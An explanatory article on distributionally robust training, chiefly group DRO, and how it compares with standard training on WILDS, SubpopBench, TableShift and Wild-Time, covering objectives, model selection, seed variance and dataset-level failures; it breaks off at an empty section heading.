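# How distributionally robust training performs on WILDS, subpopulation-shift, tabular and temporal benchmarks

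## Standard training, group DRO and the related robust objectives

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a statistical model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the training examples, where loss measures how bad a prediction is. ERM works as long as new data resemble the training data. When they differ, which is called distribution shift, accuracy can fall a long way. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which accuracy falls under such shifts, including shifts between hospitals, wildlife cameras, world regions and years.

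Group DRO, the best-known robust method, minimizes the highest loss among predefined groups of examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large neural networks, and it is still in use in 2026. How much it helps depends a good deal on the kind of shift. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on SubpopBench, a collection of 12 datasets, and found that the methods help with only some kinds of shift.

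### Domains, groups and kinds of shift

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda et al., 2026) trained a model to predict whether a patient has COVID-19 from a chest CT scan, using roughly 1,200 scans from four hospitals. Scanners and imaging protocols differ between hospitals, so each hospital is a domain, meaning a labeled source of data. In other datasets the domains are cameras, regions or years. Three of the hospitals each supplied 175 training scans with COVID-19 and about as many without. The fourth supplied 39 with and 165 without, and a model can do badly on those 39 while its overall accuracy looks fine.

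Once the program is in use, the same four hospitals might keep sending scans, but with most coming from the hospital with few COVID-19 cases. This is subpopulation shift, because only the proportions have changed. If a fifth hospital adopts the program, and its scanner produced none of the training data, the problem is domain generalization.

Koh and colleagues describe both with one pair of equations. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of examples within domain $d$. Training and test data are mixtures of these distributions with different weights:

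$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data, but the proportions differ. Under domain generalization, no test domain appears in the training data, so $q_d^{\text{train}} = 0$ wherever $q_d^{\text{test}} > 0$. Researchers usually aim for a low average test error in domain generalization and a low error on the worst test domain in subpopulation shift. Some datasets combine the two problems, such as a WILDS set of satellite images in which the test years are new but the regions are not.

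A group is a predefined subset of the examples. It can be a whole domain, but it is usually a combination of a class (the thing to predict) and an attribute, which is any other property, such as a patient's sex or the background of a photo. In a second task, Johnny and colleagues combined two sexes with four diagnoses to form eight groups. The training set had only 5 scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma, compared with 125 of women with adenocarcinoma. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It can easily be low even when the average accuracy over hundreds of patients is high.

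Such groups matter most when there is a spurious correlation, meaning that an attribute goes with a class in the training data but not in the test data. A standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa and colleagues made it by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Of the 4,795 training photos, 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background gets most training photos right but fails on birds whose background doesn't match their class.

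Yang and colleagues sort subpopulation shifts by what has changed. They treat an input $x$ as a set of core features, which really do indicate the class $y$, plus attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of the class into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

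The fraction with only core features is assumed to stay the same between training and test data. Attributes harm predictions through the middle fraction. A spurious correlation inflates it for one class, attribute imbalance makes it unreliable for rare attributes, and under attribute generalization the test data contain attributes that never occur in training. The factor $P(y)$ is the share of each class. Class imbalance means that these shares are unequal, and label shift means that they differ between training and test data.

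This scheme does not cover concept shift, in which the label for given features changes, as when doctors change the criteria for a diagnosis. Reweighting old examples can imitate such a change only to the extent that some of them already have the new label.

Researchers measure how much a distribution shift hurts accuracy by testing a model in distribution (ID), on held-out data like the training data, and out of distribution (OOD), on data from a shifted distribution. The shift gap is OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% ID to 70% OOD has a gap of −20 points. Every method also needs model selection, which means using a score on separate validation data to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and decide when to stop training.

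### The objectives

Write $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one example. With $N$ training examples, standard training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

If the examples fall into groups, this average equals $\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the mean loss in group $g$ and $p_g$ is the group's share of the data. A group with 1% of the examples therefore makes up 1% of the weight, however badly the model treats it. Group DRO drops the shares and solves

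$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this formula from a broader one, $\min_\theta \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]$, where the uncertainty set $\mathcal Q$ contains the test distributions the model should be ready for. They let $\mathcal Q$ be all mixtures of the groups. Although there are infinitely many mixtures, the worst-case loss over them equals the largest loss among the four or six groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group.

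Suppose 900 majority examples have a loss of 0.2 each and 100 minority examples have a loss of 1.0 each. Standard training minimizes the average loss, which is (900 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.28. If the minority group has weight $w$ instead of its actual share of 0.1, the loss is 0.2 + 0.8$w$. Group DRO uses the largest value of this loss, which is 1.0 at $w$ = 1, so the 900 majority examples add nothing to its objective.

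The same argument shows when group DRO has a guarantee. Under subpopulation shift, the test data are a mixture of the training groups and each group's examples follow the same distribution as in training, so the expected loss is at most that of the worst group. The bound does not apply to a fifth hospital, which is not a mixture of the other four, and a low loss at the worst training hospital may or may not carry over. Even for groups seen in training, the bound is on the expected loss, while training only lowers the loss on the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to add strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

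Group labels are often missing. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, aimed at subpopulations that nobody has identified in advance, and took the worst case over new weightings of the data without any reference to groups. Two versions are common, and both appear in Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Each gives example $i$ a weight $q_i\ge 0$, with all weights summing to one, and minimizes the worst weighted loss

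$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^N q_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO caps every weight at $q_i\le 1/(\alpha N)$, which is $1/\alpha$ times an example's weight in standard training. The worst-case weighting gives this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses, so the objective is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. When $\alpha=1$, this is the same as standard training.

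Chi-square DRO limits the total departure from equal weights instead:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Nq_i-1)^2\le\rho.$$

When $\rho=0$, all weights are equal. As $\rho$ grows, weight shifts toward high-loss examples in proportion to their loss, without the hard cap of CVaR.

For the 900 and 100 examples above, the objectives come out as follows.

| Objective | Total weight on the minority | Value |
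|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Chi-square DRO, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| CVaR DRO, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| CVaR DRO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group DRO | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CVaR DRO at $\alpha=0.1$ matches group DRO here because the minority happens to be exactly the worst tenth. More generally, if $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the CVaR objective is at least as high as every group's loss, even if the groups are unlabeled. However, the objective is pessimistic, because losses in real data vary within a group and the worst tenth then includes hard examples from across the groups, including mislabeled ones.

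Training on these objectives also requires an approximation when the dataset is large. Levy and colleagues draw a small random batch, find the worst-case weights within it and use them to take a gradient step. On average, this underestimates the true objective. With $\alpha=0.1$ and batches of 10, CVaR DRO uses only the highest loss in each batch. In the example, about 35% of batches would contain no minority example, so the estimate would average about 0.72 instead of 1.0. Larger batches shrink the error, though in Levy and colleagues' experiments on digits and ImageNet photos it was already negligible with batches as small as 10.

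### The online group DRO algorithm

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sums up group DRO roughly as follows: compute the loss of every group, pick the highest, train only on that group, repeat. Taken literally, this recipe can switch abruptly from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step, and their own version keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and moves it gradually. In the form that people use with batches, it runs like this:

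1. Start with equal weights, and draw a batch of training examples with their group labels.
2. Compute the mean loss $L_g$ of each group in the batch.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and divide by the sum so that the weights again add up to one:
$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{h}q_h\exp(\eta L_h)}.$$
4. Hold the weights fixed, take a gradient step on $\sum_g q_g L_g$ to improve the model, and go back for a new batch.

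In the example, suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and $\eta=0.5$. The majority's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.1) ≈ 0.553 and the minority's 0.5 × exp(0.5) ≈ 0.824. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.40 and 0.60. The next gradient step weights the minority's loss by 0.60, six times its weight in standard training. If the losses never changed, the minority's weight would reach 0.69 after the second update and 0.98 after the tenth. In practice, the minority's loss falls as its weight increases, and the weights settle once the group losses are equal.

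Step sizes in practice are smaller. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) fixed theirs at 0.1 in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Johnny and colleagues used 0.01, at which ten updates would raise the minority's weight in the example only to 0.52. A small batch may contain no member of some group. Johnny and colleagues count an absent group's loss as zero, so its weight gradually falls as the others grow.

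The exponential rule slightly smooths the maximum. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, for language-model training, that the rule corresponds to a "soft worst-group" objective. This objective adds a bonus for spreading the weight and stays within $\log(B)/\eta$ of the true maximum for $B$ groups. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error after $T$ steps shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but the authors report that the algorithm behaves well on them and adds less than 5% to the running time.

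Fixed weights chosen at the start cannot generally replace weights that are updated during training. For convex losses, suitable fixed weights exist, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, they may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

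A more practical problem is that the group DRO update compares raw losses, and a high loss does not always mean a neglected group. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) reports this in speech recognition, where the usual loss grows with the length of a recording. Group DRO gave Spanish, which had many long recordings, a large weight even though it was among the languages that the models recognized best. A group whose loss stays highest gains weight at every update and can end up with nearly all of it, which harms performance on the other groups.

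Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, for patients who have had different medical tests, since some combinations of tests carry less information. They subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that group could reach. Suppose the lowest reachable loss were 0.95 for the minority in the example and 0.05 for the majority. The minority could then reduce its loss by only 0.05 and the majority by 0.15, yet plain group DRO would keep focusing on the minority. The subtraction would not affect standard training, because it shifts the average loss by a constant.

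Johnny and colleagues try to stop the weights from collapsing onto one group by adding a penalty that favors equal weights. The penalty is missing from the weight update, and it cannot alter the gradient step because it does not depend on the model's parameters, so it is hard to see from their equations how it works.

### The rival methods

Benchmarks usually compare group DRO with standard training and a handful of other methods. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's last-layer features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best linear classifier changes from one domain to the next. Resampling drops or repeats some training examples until classes or groups appear equally often. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, typically larger for small classes or groups. Last-layer retraining refits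 only the final linear layer of a trained network on a small balanced set. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe the common version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

Some of the names vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for changing the probability of drawing an example, which other authors would call resampling, and "subsampling" for cutting every class or group down to the size of the smallest. Balancing by class needs only the data used in standard training, whereas CORAL, IRM and group DRO also need a domain or group label for every training example.

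## How the benchmarks split data, choose models and score them

Two other benchmarks also compare group DRO with standard training, as WILDS and SubpopBench do. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables of records, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) has six tasks in which a model trains on earlier years and is tested on later ones. In one of them, the model trains on American high-school yearbook photos up to 1970 and is tested on the later photos.

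The four suites follow different rules, and some of the disagreement between their results comes from the rules.

| | WILDS (2020) | SubpopBench (2023) | TableShift (2023) | Wild-Time (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | New domains, known groups in other proportions, or both | Mostly known groups in other proportions; unseen attributes in three datasets | New domains, such as other schools or regions | Later years |
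| Main score | Differs by dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy, ID and OOD | Mean over the test periods, and the worst period |
| Tuning | Grid search for standard training, mostly reused for other methods | 16 random trials per method | 100 trials per method | Grid search per method |
| Data and score for selection | Separate OOD validation set, scored like the test set | Validation set, by worst-group or worst-class accuracy | ID validation set, by average accuracy | Held-out examples from the training years, in three rounds |
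| Repeats | 3 seeds on most datasets, up to 10 | 3 seeds | Best model from the search, with 95% confidence intervals | 3 seeds |

### Scores, groups and tuning

Group DRO often raises accuracy on the worst group but lowers it somewhat on the others. Suppose that, on the earlier 900 majority and 100 minority examples, standard training gets 96% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, while group DRO gets 92% and 84%. Standard training then has higher average accuracy, 92.4% to 91.2%, but its worst-group accuracy is 24 points lower.

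TableShift scores models by average accuracy, which none of the robust objectives optimizes. This is reasonable for new test domains, but a poor TableShift result for group DRO is only weak evidence about whether the method protects a small group. The WILDS score depends on the task. It is accuracy on the demographic group where the model does worst for toxic online comments (CivilComments), and average accuracy at a new hospital for tumors in tissue slides (Camelyon17).

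The name "group DRO" also covers several objectives, depending on what counts as a group. In the main SubpopBench results, Yang and colleagues withhold the attributes from every method, so group DRO treats each class as a group. This version can help a rare class, but it cannot treat waterbirds on land as a separate group. They separately report runs with attributes. Gardner and colleagues run one version with domains as groups and another with classes. They omit the domain version from five of their 15 tasks because those tasks have only one training domain. In Wild-Time, the groups are overlapping windows of years.

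Of these benchmarks, WILDS has the least even tuning across methods. Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and regularization for standard training and then reused them for the other methods. They tried three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM, but left group DRO's step size at its default of 0.01. Group DRO needs strong regularization, but on the WILDS wildlife photos the best setting for standard training had no $L_2$ penalty (a regularizer that keeps a network's weights small), so group DRO ran without one too. Early stopping partly compensated, because it also keeps the training loss from vanishing. Even so, where group DRO does worse than standard training in WILDS, the settings were generally chosen for standard training.

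SubpopBench tunes each method separately before comparing them. Yang and colleagues draw 16 random combinations of hyperparameters per method, keep the one with the best validation score and rerun it with three random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

### What a poor selection rule costs

A well-tuned robust objective can still lose its advantage if researchers choose the final model by average accuracy. If the two sets of accuracies above came from two checkpoints of a single group DRO run, researchers using this rule would keep the first, which is 1.2 points more accurate on average but 24 points less accurate on the minority group.

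Yang and colleagues measured this drop in worst-group accuracy on six datasets. They trained models with many methods, recorded validation scores throughout training, and chose stopping points using several rules. They then compared the worst-group test accuracy at each chosen point with that of an oracle that selects the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. The table gives the difference in percentage points for two of the rules.

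| Dataset | Smallest group's share of training data | Stop at best overall accuracy | Stop at best worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.3% | −30.9 | −0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 4.2% | −19.9 | −0.1 |
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | 0.9% | −18.6 | −5.0 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.7% | −13.7 | −3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 2.6% | −5.1 | −0.9 |
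| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 8.6% | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Average | | −15.0 | −1.8 |

Choosing models by overall accuracy did little harm on MetaShift, where even the smallest group has a reasonable share of the data. It did the most harm on CheXpert, though the harm varied a lot between models (standard deviation 24.9 points).

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy needs no attribute labels and loses little on average, so it is useful when those labels are unavailable. It works almost perfectly on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where one class is much rarer than the other and poor accuracy on a class directly lowers the score. On CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the smallest group is blond men. Blond women greatly outnumber them, so a model can do well on the blond class as a whole and still fail on blond men. This probably explains why the rule loses 5 points there.

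The losses from the other rules fell in between. Stopping based on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies of the classes, lost 2.7 points. Stopping based on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, lost 8.4. That experiment covered only when to stop training, but Yang and colleagues also compared full model selection with and without attribute labels in the validation set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy without those labels lost less than 2 points on average. Earlier studies had reported losses above 20 points without group labels, but they selected models by average accuracy.

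For TableShift, Gardner and colleagues choose among 100 trials by average ID accuracy. If the search includes values of $\alpha$ near 1 or $\rho$ near 0, where CVaR and chi-square DRO are close to standard training, this rule will tend to favor them, and the selected "robust" model may hardly be robust. Yao and colleagues also select on data like the training data. They hold out 10% of each training period (20% for the two hospital tasks), train on the rest, and repeat this with three different holdouts. They then retrain on all the training years with the chosen hyperparameters. No later year influences the choice, which is realistic, but this procedure doesn't reward settings that cope better with change over time.

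### ID or OOD validation data

WILDS, by contrast, uses a validation set with a shift similar to the one in the test set, such as data from a fourth hospital when the test data come from a fifth. To check whether this helps, Koh and colleagues tuned standard training on both shifted and unshifted validation data for the six datasets where they could compare the two.

| Dataset | OOD test score, tuned on ID data | OOD test score, tuned on OOD data |
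|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos (macro F1) | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 (average accuracy) | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| Satellite images of land use (worst-region accuracy) | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Satellite images of wealth (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon reviews (10th-percentile accuracy) | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Code completion (accuracy on method and class names) | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones. The 10th-percentile accuracy is the level that the model's accuracy exceeds for 90% of reviewers.

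OOD validation never did worse, but it made no difference on half of the datasets. The only large gain was on Camelyon17, where ID accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.2%. The experiment covers only standard training, so it doesn't show whether group DRO gains more or less from OOD validation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that selecting models on ID data led to higher OOD accuracy on DomainBed, a collection of domain generalization datasets. This is the opposite of the WILDS result. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the conflict. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed datasets have a few that can look very different, such as cartoons and photos. The exact selection procedures also differed. It seems plausible that an OOD validation set is useful to the extent that its shift resembles the one in the test set, so accuracy on cartoons would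 be a poor guide to accuracy on photos. TableShift follows the DomainBed procedure.

Even in WILDS, the validation data can resemble the test data only loosely. On Camelyon17, standard training reaches 84.9% accuracy at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Runs with nearly the same validation accuracy can have very different test accuracy, so choosing runs by validation accuracy doesn't reliably find those that do well on the test.

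### What counts as in-distribution

The size of a shift gap also depends on where the ID score comes from. Held-out training data are the simplest choice, but they may be easier to predict than the OOD test set. In the WILDS wheat dataset, a model learns to find wheat heads in European fields and is tested on North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow close together. If the test fields are denser, even a model trained on them will be less accurate there, and the comparison will overstate the effect of the shift.

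Koh and colleagues therefore describe five ways to build an ID baseline:

- **Test-to-test:** train a second model on data from the test distribution and test it there. This is the cleanest comparison, but it needs about as much labeled data from the test domains as there is training data, and none of the ten datasets has enough.
- **Mixed-to-test:** replace part of the training data with data from the test domains, then test on what remains of the test set. WILDS uses this for wheat, both satellite datasets and a set of cell images.
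- **Train-to-train:** test on held-out training data. This is reasonable for the wildlife photos, because the 323 cameras are split at random and the new ones should be about as hard as the old.
- **Average:** compare the worst group's accuracy with the average over everyone. WILDS does this for CivilComments and Amazon reviews, where many groups are too small to train on separately.
- **Random split:** shuffle all the data before dividing it. WILDS does this for a dataset of molecules, to match earlier work.

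The choice of baseline makes a large difference. For land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region is 57.4% on held-out training data, which suggests a drop of about 25 points. With the mixed-to-test baseline, the drop is 16.3 points. Camelyon17's official train-to-train drop is 22.9 points, but when Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, a difference of only 11.9 points. They think 82.9% probably underestimates what a model could achieve there, because one slide is very little data.

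Comparing the worst group's score with the average requires more caution, because the lowest of many group scores will usually be below the average even if nothing has shifted. The 36-point gap on CivilComments is therefore not comparable with a 16-point gap between old and new satellite images.

A proper baseline can also show that a gap is not caused by the distribution shift. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset of New York police stops for WILDS but left it out. The task is to predict whether a pedestrian has a weapon, and accuracy differed widely between racial groups. Training a model specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy, which made up more than 90% of the stops, did not reduce the differences. The labels for these groups seem to be noisier, which reweighting cannot fix.

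WILDS, TableShift and Wild-Time include only data on which accuracy clearly drops, so they can't show how often shifts are harmful in general. For Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues also tried several dates for dividing each dataset into past and future, then kept the date that gave standard training the largest performance gap between the two periods. If part of that gap was due to chance, this choice slightly disadvantages standard training relative to the other methods.

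### Differences between seeds

Two runs of the same method can score very differently. Koh and colleagues trained ten models with each method on Camelyon17 because the results varied. Standard training averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and group DRO averaged 68.4% with a standard deviation of 7.3. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 1.9-point gap doesn't show that either method is better. When they tuned on ID data instead, standard training varied by 0.1 points at the training hospitals but by 4.9 at the test hospital.

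Camelyon17 has an extreme standard deviation. The average in WILDS, excluding the two datasets scored on small groups, is 2.6 points out-of-distribution (OOD) and 2.0 points in-distribution (ID).

The problem is worse with three seeds. On Wild-Time's hospital mortality task, Yao and colleagues report an average AUROC of 72.9 for standard training, with a standard deviation of 9.0. If another method varied as much, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 7 points. On the satellite image task the standard deviation is 0.25, so a one-point difference there is probably real.

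The confidence intervals in TableShift measure how far a score could be off because the test set is finite, but they do not include variation between training runs. The intervals are very narrow on the largest datasets. For predicting who votes in US presidential elections, however, Gardner and colleagues list a shift gap of −2.6 points with a standard error of 1.6. That gap is not significant at the usual 95% level, even though a task needed a significant gap to be included.

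Neither seeds nor these intervals account for the choice of test domain. Camelyon17 has a single test hospital, which Koh and colleagues picked because its slides looked the most different from the rest. More seeds would give a more precise estimate of accuracy at that hospital, but the most accurate method there could still be less accurate than others at a different hospital.

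## WILDS datasets where group DRO did not beat standard training

Group DRO scored higher than standard training on CivilComments and lower on the other nine WILDS datasets, listed below. Koh and colleagues ran these comparisons in 2020 and 2021 with networks common at the time, such as ResNet-50 for photos.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal species in a photo from a motion-triggered camera | 323 cameras | Macro F1 |
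| Camelyon17 | Detect tumor tissue in a small patch of a lymph node slide | 5 hospitals | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Tell from a microscope image which of 1,139 genetic treatments some cells received | 51 experiments | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the results of 128 lab tests on a molecule | 120,084 scaffolds (clusters of molecules with a similar structure) | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Find the wheat heads in a photo of a field | 47 imaging sessions | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |
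| FMoW | Sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use | 16 years and 5 regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image | 23 countries, urban and rural | Correlation with true wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating from the text of a review | Thousands of reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy over reviewers |
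| Py150 | Predict the next token in Python code | 8,421 code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks the molecules that test positive above the rest. In the first five datasets, all the test domains are new and the score is some kind of average. The last four also have new years, countries, reviewers or repositories in the test set, but they are scored on a subgroup that matters more or that models tend to do badly on.

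### Which differences are larger than the noise

The next table gives the OOD test scores, with standard deviations in parentheses. The last column gives standard errors calculated from those deviations and the number of runs. Koh and colleagues trained ten models per method on Camelyon17, used five splits on PovertyMap, and trained three models per method on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
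|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | −7.1 | 1.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | −1.9 | 3.1 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | −6.9 | 0.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | −4.8 | 0.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | −3.3 | 1.6 |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
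| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | −2.0 | 0.1 |

With only three runs per method, a difference should be nearly three standard errors before it is convincing. By that standard, group DRO clearly did worse on iWildCam, RxRx1, MolPCBA and Py150. The Py150 difference is small, but the results hardly vary between runs.

On GlobalWheat, group DRO scored lower than standard training by only about two standard errors, but the difference is probably real. On the validation fields, mostly in Asia, standard training reached 68.6% and group DRO 66.2%, each with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

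Standard training did better than group DRO on Camelyon17, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon, but these results don't show that either method is better. If the two were equally good, standard training would come out ahead on all four by chance about one time in 16. But Koh and colleagues mostly tuned the shared settings for standard training, so a slight advantage for it isn't surprising.

Standard training's lead on Amazon may come from one run in which the reviewer at the 10th percentile had one more correct prediction. Group DRO scored 53.3% in all three runs, and the averages for all four methods that Koh and colleagues tried are consistent with runs of 52.0%, 53.3% or 54.7%, which are 39, 40 and 41 correct predictions out of 75.

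Other robust methods also did poorly against standard training on these datasets. CORAL scored higher only on iWildCam (32.8 against 31.0), and that difference is again within the noise for three runs. IRM scored below standard training on all eight of the datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it, and below group DRO on seven of them.

### Why training for the worst domain lowered the scores

Lowering the loss at the worst training domain helps with new domains only to the extent that they resemble it. Suppose a standard model has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 at three training hospitals, and group DRO brings all three to 0.35. The loss then falls by 0.15 at a new hospital like the third and rises by 0.15 at one like either of the others. If the new hospital is equally likely to resemble any of the three, its expected loss rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

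This applies fairly directly to iWildCam. Its new cameras are a random draw from the same pool as the training cameras, so the average training loss is a better guide to the loss on new cameras than the highest loss on any one training camera.

Group DRO also did worse on domains that the model had seen, so a poor match between old and new domains can't be the whole explanation. On iWildCam, its macro F1 on held-out photos from the training cameras was 37.5, compared with 47.0 for standard training. On RxRx1, its accuracy for the training experiments was 28.1%, compared with 35.9%. Its scores fell less on new domains than those of standard training (by 13.6 points compared with 16.0 on iWildCam, and 5.1 compared with 6.0 on RxRx1), but only because they started lower.

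Some loss of average accuracy is expected when a method concentrates on the worst domain. These ID scores pool all the training domains, so they don't show whether the worst camera or experiment improved. But a drop of 8 or 9 points is large, and there are reasons to think that group DRO often put weight on the wrong domains.

#### Many small domains

The number of photos per camera varies widely among the 243 training cameras in iWildCam. Across the whole dataset, it ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. When a camera has few photos, its loss can be high by chance. If a model's true error rate is 30% on every camera, about 5 in every 100 cameras with ten photos will still show an error rate of 60% or more. Group DRO cannot distinguish these cameras from ones where the model's true error rate is high.

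The weight updates are even noisier because they use small batches of training photos. Koh and colleagues used batches of 16 on iWildCam and, for group DRO, sampled every camera with equal probability, so each camera appeared in only about 6% of batches, usually with a single photo. Equal sampling also meant that training used each photo from a camera with the median number of photos about 44 times as often as each photo from a camera with 8,494 photos.

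Wrong labels also make some cameras' losses misleading. The cameras take photos in bursts, and Koh and colleagues note that some ecologists label a whole burst with the same animal, even if it has left the frame in some of the photos. A camera with many mislabeled photos will have a high loss however much weight group DRO gives it.

On iWildCam, group DRO did worse than standard training on rare species. Their average accuracies at the new cameras were similar (72.7% for group DRO and 71.6% for standard training, with standard deviations of at least 2 points), but group DRO scored 7.1 points lower on macro F1, which counts each species equally. About a third of the photos contain no animal, so a model can keep a good average while missing many rare species. Cameras are also a poor proxy for species, since a rare animal may live near cameras whose overall loss is low. But giving every species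 equal weight didn't help either, with a macro F1 of 26.2.

The domains are even smaller in OGB-MolPCBA. Its 44,930 training scaffolds contain 7.8 molecules on average, and every test scaffold has just one. Koh and colleagues attribute the robust methods' poor results on this dataset mainly to underfitting, meaning the models didn't fit even the training data well. CORAL and IRM reached an average precision of only 20.0 and 15.9 on the training molecules, compared with 36.1 for standard training. Settings chosen to suit standard training are a weaker explanation here than for other datasets, because Koh and colleagues chose the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) separately for each method.

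#### Domains that are hard for their own reasons

Domain size matters less in RxRx1 because each of the 33 training experiments has about 1,200 images, usually one for each treatment. But the experiments use four types of human cell, and models have the lowest accuracy on the rarest type, which appears in only three training experiments. Group DRO probably put much of its weight on those three, which would leave only three heavily weighted images to learn from for most treatments. Only one of the 14 test experiments uses that cell type, so even a large improvement on it would hardly affect the average.

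In these runs, group DRO differed from standard training in two ways. It sampled all domains equally often, and it shifted weight toward domains with a high loss. RxRx1 also helps to separate these effects because its domains are experiments of almost the same size. Sampling them equally changes little, so the 6.9-point drop in accuracy probably comes from the shifting weights.

The same seems true of iWildCam, because CORAL also gave all cameras equal weight and did not lose accuracy. On Py150, CORAL and group DRO both scored 65.9%, so giving large and small repositories equal weight may be the main reason for both methods' lower accuracy.

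In GlobalWheat, 13 of the 18 training sessions were in France, and some sessions had only 20 or 30 photos while the largest had 747. Sessions also differ in how hard the wheat is to see. Two test sessions in Arizona had high-contrast photos with wheat heads hidden under leaves. Accuracy on those two reached only 49% and 35%, even after Koh and colleagues moved half the photos from every test session into the training set. If a training session has a similar problem, group DRO can put a lot of weight on it for little gain.

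#### A few large domains

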